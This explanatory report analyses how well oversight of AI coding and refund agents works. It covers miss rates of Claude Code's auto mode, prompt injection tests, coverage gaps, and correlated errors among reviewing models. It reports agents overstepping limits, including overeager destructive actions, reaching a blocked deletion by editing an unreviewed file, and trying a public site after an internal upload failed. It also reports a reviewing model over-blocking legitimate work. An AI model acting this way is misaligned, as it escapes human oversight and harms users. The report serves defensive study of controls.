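Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

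These rates are shares of the flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each ended in serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not publish the counts needed to rule this out.

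Users also chose which mode to use. Anthropic advised people to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work where a mistake could do serious damage. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it cannot show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

### Why the miss rate ranges from 11 to 81 percent

Auto mode missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The earlier figure of 17 percent came from 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent, so the two results may not differ. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody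 noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR", which does not mention overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic reports that it found no change to the model's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". They placed similar jobs that the agent should leave alone next to the right one. The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them would have affected a forbidden target. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0 percent with a margin of 73.8 to 87.4. It also blocked 22 of the 111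 permitted actions.

This is partly because many actions never reached the reviewing model. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the project file that listed the objects, which had the same effect. Auto mode does not review such edits, and the agent took 51 of the forbidden actions this way. Of the 91 that the reviewing model did check, it missed 64, or 70.3 percent.

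The rest of the explanation comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November they ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewing model missed 54 percent of the forbidden actions, Qwen Code's missed 80 percent and Codex's missed 93 percent. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, in one task the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

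Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and software component the agent could touch, and had the reviewing models judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 percent, and its rate of blocking permitted actions fell from 42 to 2 percent. A stronger model gave no comparable gain. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut the misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. As a result, it blocked far more legitimate work.

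| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed | What counted as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% | Clearly dangerous commands |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Actions that staff refused or someone later flagged |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | Changes to targets outside the answer key |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | The same |
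| Yang and colleagues, first run | 24 | 54% | The same |
| Yang and colleagues, repeated with the rule stated | 24 | 8% | The same |

Many of the misses were real failures by Anthropic's own standard, even though nobody gave the reviewing model the rule that the agent broke. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode should block includes a case in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name. People often give agents vague instructions like this, and canceling the wrong job does the same harm whoever is at fault. The 81 percent figure reflects the combined effect of the reviewing model, the unreviewed edits and vague requests on deliberately hard cases. It does not predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, as Ji and colleagues warn.

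The verdicts also vary from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden Claude Code actions three times, the reviewing model missed 13, then 10, then 16. An auditor who replayed a dangerous action once and saw it blocked could not conclude that it would be blocked the next time.

The retailer's standing instructions could say that the agent may refund only orders belonging to the customer who wrote the email. If the results for coding agents carry over, this rule would help a reviewing model considerably. It would also make the model less necessary, because once the rule is written down, the gateway can check the order's owner in the database. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. A company that writes its own will leave things out, and the reviewing model will have to judge the cases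 that the instructions don't cover.

### What the reviewing model has to go on

Reviewing models also need facts to apply the rules. With the rules stated, Yang and colleagues gave various reviewing models the results that tools had returned, which Claude Code withholds from its reviewing model. The overall miss rate fell from 9 to 2 percent. For canceled jobs, where the command contains only a number, it fell from 60 to 4 percent. Before the researchers stated the rules, the same information had not reduced misses. Tool results can also contain planted instructions, which is why Anthropic withholds them from the reviewing model. The researchers' tests did not cover this risk.

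Even a complete transcript may not show what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that deletes temporary files before rebuilding a program. In a project with a changed script, the same command deletes the source code. They tested six existing approval systems on tasks with harm hidden in this way, and between 35.3 and 94.1 percent of the tasks ended in harm. One of the six was auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as the reviewer.

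Caper, the researchers' own system, first runs each command in a sandbox, reports the effects to a reviewing model and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the command. It reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8 percent and blocked only 1.0 percent of matching harmless tasks. The method suits coding agents because most of their effects stay on one machine. The retailer cannot take back an email sent in a trial run, but it could show the reviewing model the full message and the customer's record before sending it.

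### Tests with attackers

Anthropic commissioned two tests against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The reviewing model's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had not been given. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with auto mode on. But with auto mode off, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

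Published defenses have often done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher's report from later that August, in which attacks on auto mode succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of runs.

### When people look closely

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. The experiment with testers is better evidence, because everyone in it faced a command they should have refused.

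Its result fits earlier research. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green argues that people cannot do this reliably, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. The policies then create a false sense of security and shift blame for bad decisions from the agency that adopted the algorithm to the person who signed off on them. At the retailer, an employee who clicks through 200 refunds a day could be blamed for a mistaken one.

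Green wrote about government decisions, where an official may have hours to study one case. Approving an agent's commands is a different task, but it raises the same difficulties. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews research on privacy notices and security warnings, which has long found limits to asking people to approve things they cannot fully evaluate. Interviews and surveys can mislead here too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

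However, people do scrutinize some decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39 percent of the plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change. The difference is good evidence that people pay attention when a decision seems worth their time, but weaker evidence that they catch danger, because a user may reject a plan for being slow, incomplete or not to their taste.

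Even attentive people may miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, so a log of their actions would have made their oversight look thorough, but they often failed to obtain the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

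Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated that advice when it published the 13.6 percent figure. The advice is consistent with the figure if careful reviewers catch much more than people clicking through prompts. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured how much careful experts catch when the stakes are real.

The retailer could raise the approval threshold so that employees receive fewer requests, and show them the order history from the database alongside the agent's summary. To measure how many false claims they catch, it could occasionally slip in one that the gateway will not pay out. If employees refused 40 of 50 such claims, their catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 percent. That figure would cover only the kinds of false claim the retailer thought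 to include.

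## What happens when only some agents or actions are covered?

A catch rate applies only to the actions that reach a control. If the retailer's employees stop 80 percent of the false claims they review, they still stop none of the refunds an agent issues without asking them. Protection therefore also depends on coverage, the share of agents, actions or risk that passes through a control.

### The coverage formula

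Let the total risk from a company's agents be 1. Risk here means expected loss: the cost of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up. Suppose a share *c* of that risk passes through a control, and the control catches a share *e* of what it receives. Two parts remain. One is 1 − *c*, which never reaches the control. The other is *c*(1 − *e*), which reaches the control and gets through. Together they give:

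residual risk = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *ce*

If *e* is 0.89, the share of dangerous commands that auto mode stopped in Anthropic's experiment, full coverage leaves 11 percent of the risk. If coverage, *c*, is only 0.75, the residual is 1 − 0.75 × 0.89, or 33 percent, which is three times as much even though the control works as well as before. At that coverage, even a control that never missed anything would leave 25 percent.

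A company can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Starting from 75 percent coverage and an 89 percent catch rate, ten more points of coverage would cut the residual from 33 to 24 percent, and ten more points of catch rate would cut it to 26 percent. The gains are similar, but raising the catch rate to 99 percent means eliminating ten of every eleven misses, while raising coverage may only mean connecting a few more agents to an existing gateway.

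The tests of auto mode by Ji and colleagues give values for both terms, if every forbidden action counts as equally risky. The reviewing model received 91 of the 142 forbidden actions and stopped 27 of those, so *c* was 0.64 and *e* was 0.30. Their product is 0.19, which accounts for the 81 percent miss rate. Even a perfect reviewing model would have missed the 36 percent of forbidden actions that never reached it.

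### When the riskiest part is outside

A company can count its agents more easily than it can measure their risk, so it is likely to report coverage as a share of agents. Suppose the retailer has 20 agents and 15 of them go through the gateway. Its coverage by count, *n*, is 75 percent. If each uncovered agent carries *k* times the risk of a covered one, the share of risk covered is:

*c* = *n* / (*n* + *k*(1 − *n*))

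The table gives the results for *n* = 0.75.

| Risk of an uncovered agent, relative to a covered one | Share of risk covered | Residual risk if the control catches 89% | Residual risk if the control is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 97% | 14% | 3% |
| Half | 86% | 24% | 14% |
| Equal | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| Three times | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Nine times | 25% | 78% | 75% |

Partial coverage can work well if the company starts with its most dangerous agents. The retailer would be near the top of the table if it put the refund agent behind the gateway first and left the agent that drafts product descriptions for later. Connecting the easy agents first, and exempting teams that said their work was too urgent or needed unusually broad access, would put it near the bottom.

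Some companies do seem to leave their most dangerous agents with weak controls. In a July survey by the news site VentureBeat, only 18 percent of 116 enterprises isolated their highest-risk agents (cited in Columbus, 2026, *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*). The survey does not give a value for *k*, and some of the other companies may control those agents in other ways.

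Attackers make partial coverage a bigger problem because they can choose a route that avoids the control. Suppose half of the attackers who would have gone through the control find the gap and use it instead. Coverage of attacks then falls from 75 to 37.5 percent, and the residual at an 89 percent catch rate rises from 33 to 67 percent. If all of them find the gap, the control stops no attacks, whatever its catch rate. Honest mistakes are not aimed at gaps, so the retailer should estimate *c* separately for mistakes and for attacks.

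An agent can also try an action that no control covers without any attacker involved, because something blocked its first attempt. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode reviewed the second attempt and denied it. A control attached only to the internal drive would not have covered that attempt.

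### Accounts without a second login factor

An attacker can start a large breach from one account that has no second login factor, such as a code from a phone. Three large breaches began this way.

- Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline after an attack in May 2021. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the attackers had come in through an old remote-access profile that the company had not meant to keep in use. The profile needed only a password.
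- Change Healthcare handles medical claims for a large part of the US health system. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate that the attackers in February 2024 had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal without a second factor.
- Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had guessed the password of an old test account, which also lacked a second factor. From there they reached the email of senior executives.

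High coverage by count gives little assurance here. If 99.9 percent of a company's 10,000 accounts require a second factor, ten do not, and an attacker who tries common passwords on every account may need only one of those ten. At least two of these three entry points were still in place although ordinary work no longer depended on them. The retailer's equivalent could be the trial version of its refund agent, if the team stopped using it and never revoked its key.

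### How agents end up outside a control

A company can connect an agent to a gateway only if it knows the agent exists. According to Columbus, the security company CrowdStrike says that one Fortune 500 customer searched its laptops and other devices in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents, though it had approved only 300.

The figure needs caution because CrowdStrike sells the product that did the counting and would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without the company's knowledge. CrowdStrike also estimates that companies have about 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, 18,000 agents would belong to 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company has. Either the ratio does not fit this customer or the two figures count different things. To measure its coverage, a company first has to decide what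 counts as one agent.

Shared accounts create a gap that is harder to find. Suppose the retailer sets its payment system to accept agents' refund requests only through the gateway. If the agent logs in with the support team's account, the payment system treats its request as a staff request and does not apply the rule.

A direct connection is a route to a tool that the control does not watch, and it can appear long after a company has mapped the others. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository, and the plugin started a small server on the same machine. The server stole credentials every time the agent called a tool. A control that inspected only the agent's prompts would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had manipulated the model. CrowdStrike chose a scenario that suits its own product, which runs on the machine, but the retailer could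 face the same problem if an employee added a plugin to an agent after the company had set up the gateway.

### Exemptions and allow rules in Claude Code

People also open gaps on purpose, usually to save time. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt.

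Most of these allow rules were broad. A narrow rule might permit only the command that runs a project's tests, but five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data to an outside address. So nearly everyone who had written an allow rule had removed most of the protection. The share of users with allow rules was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

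Auto mode suspends the broad rules while it is on, because commands would otherwise skip the reviewing model. The rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. An auditor who reads only that file cannot tell whether the rules were in force when the agent took a given action.

Making auto mode the default extends coverage mainly to people who had never chosen a mode. Anthropic did not change the setting for users who had already chosen a different default, though some of them may get a one-time prompt to switch. Users who had deliberately turned the checks off could therefore keep them off, and they may be the ones Anthropic most needed to reach. Company administrators can set a default for their whole organization.

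Setting *c* at 0.75 for Claude Code leaves a third of the risk, but only if unchecked sessions are, on average, as risky as checked ones. One developer may switch off the checks inside a disposable test environment, where the agent can do little damage, and another on a laptop that holds the keys to a production database. Anthropic says that constant prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, to bypass the checks, so at least some people do it out of fatigue rather than because the work is safe. If an unchecked session carries half the risk of a checked one, the table gives a residual of 24 percent, and if it carries three times the risk, the residual is 56 percent.

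Those figures also hold only if auto mode reviewed every session that started with checks on. Some of those sessions relied on a person clicking "allow" instead, and testers who did that caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. A user can also change modes partway through a session. The 25 percent figure is good evidence that bypassing is common, but nobody can convert it into a share of harm without knowing what the agents could reach in each session.

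### EINSTEIN and the traffic it did not inspect

The US government ran into several of these problems with EINSTEIN, formally the National Cybersecurity Protection System. The Department of Homeland Security uses it to inspect traffic between the internet and civilian agencies' networks, most of which long predate it. *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found gaps at several stages.

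All 23 agencies required to use the detection sensors had sent some traffic through them. But agencies had not ensured that all their traffic went through the sensors, partly because the department had given them no guidance on how to do this. Only five of the 23 were receiving the service that also blocks attacks, which covered email and internet address lookups but not web page content. The sensors also could not detect threats in certain other types of traffic. Agencies did not have to tell the department when their traffic changed, and the department had not analyzed that traffic in detail.

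The sensors compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns of known malicious data. GAO checked the signatures against the vulnerabilities published in 2014 for five common programs, including Java, Flash and Microsoft Office. The signatures covered 29 of the 489 vulnerabilities, about 6 percent, to some degree. The share for individual programs ranged from 1.2 to 80 percent.

The 6 percent comes from comparing lists, not from a test with live attacks, so it doesn't measure the share of attacks the sensors caught. Attackers use some vulnerabilities much more than others. An April 2015 alert from the department's response team listed the 30 they targeted most. The sensors could have caught far more than 6 percent of attacks if their signatures matched the popular vulnerabilities, or less if they matched obscure ones.

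Officials accepted the analysis but said EINSTEIN was never meant to protect against every vulnerability. Agencies had their own detection systems for common flaws, they said, and EINSTEIN was meant for attackers backed by foreign states. The results were better by that standard, with signatures giving reasonable coverage for eight of 12 advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who pursue a target over a long period) and partial coverage for the other four. GAO answered that this still left gaps against the kind of attacker that mattered most to the department.

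The department's defense is reasonable if another control covers what EINSTEIN does not. But officials told GAO that some agencies had no robust detection of their own and relied more heavily on EINSTEIN, so the control that was supposed to fill the gap was weak or absent at those agencies. The department's performance measures could not show how much this mattered, because they did not gauge the accuracy or effectiveness of detection.

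Gaps at successive stages compound. Suppose the retailer has listed agents that account for 90 percent of its risk, 90 percent of the risk from those agents goes through the gateway, and the gateway inspects 90 percent of what arrives. Coverage is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. If the gateway catches 89 percent of the risk it inspects, 35 percent of the total risk remains. Three teams could each report 90 percent for their own stage, and the company could easily mistake that for its overall coverage.

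### Controls that stop working without notice

A company can also lose coverage it once had. The credit bureau Equifax inspected encrypted traffic with a device that needed a valid digital certificate to read it. The certificate expired, and the traffic kept flowing without inspection. In 2017 attackers spent weeks copying personal data on well over 100 million people.

Official accounts differ on how long the device was blind. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* puts it at 19 months, while a 2018 GAO report says the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. Either way, the device was already blind when the attack began. The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, so the cause was probably how Equifax managed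 certificates rather than one person's mistake.

A control "fails open" if actions continue when it stops working, and "fails closed" if they stop too. The device at Equifax failed open. The retailer can have its gateway fail closed, because a customer can usually wait an hour for a refund. The choice is harder for an agent whose work cannot wait, and a company that lets a control fail open needs a way to find out quickly that it has stopped working.

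A day with no blocked requests may mean that no agent misbehaved, or that the gateway has stopped checking. To find out whether the gateway still works, the retailer could have a test account request a $501 refund on a dummy order every hour and alert an engineer whenever the gateway fails to block it. This test would expose a fault like the one at Equifax within an hour, but only on the route the test request takes, so it would miss an agent that uses another route.

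### Measuring the denominator

Large AI developers also have gaps in coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review that found OpenAI was not monitoring some of its internal agent activity. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reported that the company had extended its monitoring. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also audits current internal traffic to test the system.

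To check a claim about "every" run, someone needs a list of runs that does not come from the monitoring system. Checking any other control added to agents likewise requires a separate record of everything that should have gone through it. Gusto says that auto mode blocked something in about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May. A company can compile a figure like that from the control's own records, but those records leave out sessions that the control never received.

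Most companies already keep three kinds of records that they can compare with their register of approved agents.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Company machines that contact an AI provider | Agents that run on a vendor's servers, and models that run on the machine itself |
| Bills and expense claims | Paid accounts with AI providers and agent vendors | Free accounts, and agents that come as part of other software |
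| Credential records | Keys and logins that open company systems, and when someone or something used them | Agents that use an employee's login |

Anything that appears in these records but not in the register is either an unlisted agent or a false alarm. If an agent is in the register but not in the records, the team may have retired it without revoking its key, or the agent may be using a route that nobody records.

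Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who heads security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is to identify the agents and map them to their effective permissions. Those permissions roughly indicate risk, since an agent with a payment key can do more damage than one that can only read the product catalog. Software can keep a list of agents up to date. In another CrowdStrike demonstration, the product found an engineer's agent and registered it without human involvement. But someone still has to decide whether the agent should have its access and who is responsible for it.

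Some agents may appear in none of the records. A company can estimate how many with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose it finds 60 agents in network records and 50 in credential records, with 40 in both, for a total of 70 different agents. The network records contain 40 of the 50 agents in the credential records, or 80 percent. If they also contain 80 percent of all agents, the total is 60 / 0.8, or 75, so about five remain undiscovered. If 45 of the agents are in the register, it covers about 60 percent of the estimated total.

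The estimate assumes that an agent missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. That is doubtful, because an agent that runs on a model stored on an employee's laptop and uses the employee's login could be missing from both. Agents like that make the estimate too low, so 75 is probably a minimum.

The retailer can measure coverage of a specific harm more directly by starting from the system where the harm would happen. Its payment provider records every refund, whoever requested it. Suppose the provider lists 10,000 refunds in a month, worth $400,000, and the gateway's log contains 9,600 of them, worth $300,000. The gateway covered 96 percent of refunds by number but only 75 percent by value. For refunds, value is a much closer measure of risk than the number of requests, though it is still imperfect.

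Employees may have issued some of the 400 refunds that bypassed the gateway, and those refunds do not count against its coverage of agents. The retailer cannot tell which refunds these were while the agent and the support team share a login. If the agent issued all 400, the gateway covered 75 percent of agent refunds by value. If employees issued them all, it covered 100 percent. With an 89 percent catch rate, and using value as a proxy for risk, the residual risk could be from 11 to 33 percent. Giving the agent its own account would let the retailer calculate a single figure.

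## Do more layers mean more protection?

A company whose reviewing model misses 10 percent of dangerous actions may add a second reviewer. If the second also misses 10 percent, independently of the first, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. A third such reviewer would reduce that to 0.1 percent. This multiplication is the usual argument for defense in depth, the practice of putting several safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could do.

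Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the second layer is as likely to catch an action the first missed as it is to catch any other. That often isn't true, because the actions that get past one layer tend to be hard to recognize.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate its effect. Let *q* be the probability that a layer misses a dangerous action, and let *β* be the share of those misses that have a common cause and so affect both layers together. The remaining misses are independent. Then:

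probability that both miss ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

If *q* is 0.1 and a tenth of each layer's misses are shared, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 1.8 percent. That is nearly twice the 1 percent expected if the layers' misses were independent.

The relative error from assuming independence grows as the layers improve. Two layers that each miss 1 percent would together miss 0.01 percent if they were independent. With *β* at 0.1, they miss about 0.11 percent, eleven times as much.

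Extra layers also soon stop helping much. If the shared misses defeat every layer, a third layer with a 10 percent miss rate lowers the total from 1.8 to 1.07 percent, and a fourth lowers it to 1.01 percent. No number of layers can bring it below 1 percent. With three layers in place, halving *β* would help the company more than adding a fourth, because it would cut the total to about 0.6 percent.

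### A person and a model reviewing the same commands

Companies rarely know *β* for their own controls. Anthropic's experiment allows a check of independence in one case, because its 1,053 testers reviewed the same dangerous commands as auto mode. Anthropic does not report a combined catch rate, but its counts are enough to calculate one.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
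| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 13.6 percent of all commands. If their decisions had been independent of auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they blocked six. Together, testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), compared with about 953 (90.5 percent) if their decisions had been independent.

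Shared misses meant that the testers added about ten fewer caught commands than they should have, a loss of more than half. But the second layer added little mainly because it was weak, since even fully independent testers would have raised the catch rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

Testers blocked 14.6 percent of the commands that auto mode caught and 5.2 percent of those it missed. If the 1,053 cases were separate trials, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred experiments. The evidence is weaker if many testers received the same few commands. A likely reason for the gap is that some dangerous commands look harmless to almost any reviewer. A shared component cannot explain it, because the testers and auto mode had no software in common.

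The calculation also combines decisions that the testers and auto mode made separately. In a real chain, the person would see only what auto mode had let through. The experiment did not test whether people would then look harder because they had fewer prompts to read, or relax because a model had already checked the action.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The high reliability expected of this method depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

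Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

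About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent this, since the common faults they analyzed involved programs from both. The programmer with the most real-time experience also made mistakes that others made.

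Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They caution that their result applies to one small program, and do not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements.

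A company cannot always find out by testing whether its layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where the required failure rate is extremely low. If two independent layers each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, both would miss about one in a million, so a tester would need millions of dangerous actions to confirm that rate. At the miss rates reported for today's reviewing models, though, a tester could learn a good deal from a few thousand cases.

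### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A retailer may buy a reviewing model from another company to check its agent's actions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how much difference such a choice makes by comparing the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another.

When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

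After the researchers accounted for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If a company upgrades both its agent and its reviewing model, the two may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

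Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. A reviewing model could approve an agent's mistake for the same reason.

These figures can't be converted directly into a miss rate. A reviewing model chooses only between "allow" and "block", so two that miss the same action necessarily give the same wrong answer. The retailer needs to know how often they miss the same actions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, using 17 models that answer questions about images. Whether one model got a question right correlated with whether another did at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. The paper estimates that the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

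Other researchers have reached similar numbers. Kohli (2026), as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports, found that nine leading models from seven families, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. The calculation uses a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their effective number is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges count as only two independent judges when the correlation between them, *ρ*, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.3. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation, not the probability that every judge is wrong at once.

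The evidence on whether using a different model family helps is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found that models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme cases. Errors were not detectably more alike within a family than across families. Choosing models for their diversity, rather than by family, seems to help modestly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. They gave about one fewer wrong answer per hundred on a broad knowledge test and four fewer per hundred on a very hard one.

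The protection from extra reviewers also depends on how a company combines their decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. If the retailer lets any reviewer block a refund, a minority that correctly objects can't be outvoted. But five independent reviewers that each wrongly block 2 percent of honest refunds would together block 9.6 percent of them.

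To find errors that all its reviewers miss, the retailer would need test cases with known answers. It can't find these errors by looking for cases where the reviewers disagree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect.

### How chemical plants count their layers

Engineers in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have formal rules for how much risk reduction they may credit to a safeguard. In layers of protection analysis, they start with an event that could cause an accident, estimate how often it happens, and multiply by each layer's probability of failing when needed.

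Suppose the refund agent requests 100 wrongful refunds a year, and three layers each fail one time in ten. Multiplying 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives 0.1 wrongful refunds a year, or one every ten years. If only one of the layers should be counted, ten wrongful refunds get through each year.

For this reason, an analyst may include only independent protection layers in the multiplication. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a safety consultancy, gives three minimum conditions:

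- The layer must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed.
- It must be independent of the event that started the trouble and of the other layers in the calculation.
- It must be auditable, so that someone can check periodically that it still works and fails no more often than claimed.

If one cause could disable two layers, the analyst may count only one of them, and a cautious analyst counts the one more likely to fail. The same safeguard can count as a layer for one kind of accident but not for another.

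IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, also limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for its ordinary control system, which keeps temperatures, flows and pressures in their normal range. The 2003 edition required the claimed reduction to stay below a factor of 10, which means failing one time in ten, unless engineers had designed the system to the safety standard (IEC, 2003). The limit is deliberately cautious. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, lists published failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1 for such systems but uses 0.1 in its own calculations.

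A later edition allows a factor of exactly 10. It also limits how many parts of one accident scenario may depend on the same control system. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of a committee that works on the standard, says in a Kenexis podcast that the limit is two. If a failure of the control system starts the accident, that failure counts as one of the two. Strict independence would allow only one, which the committee considered too restrictive.

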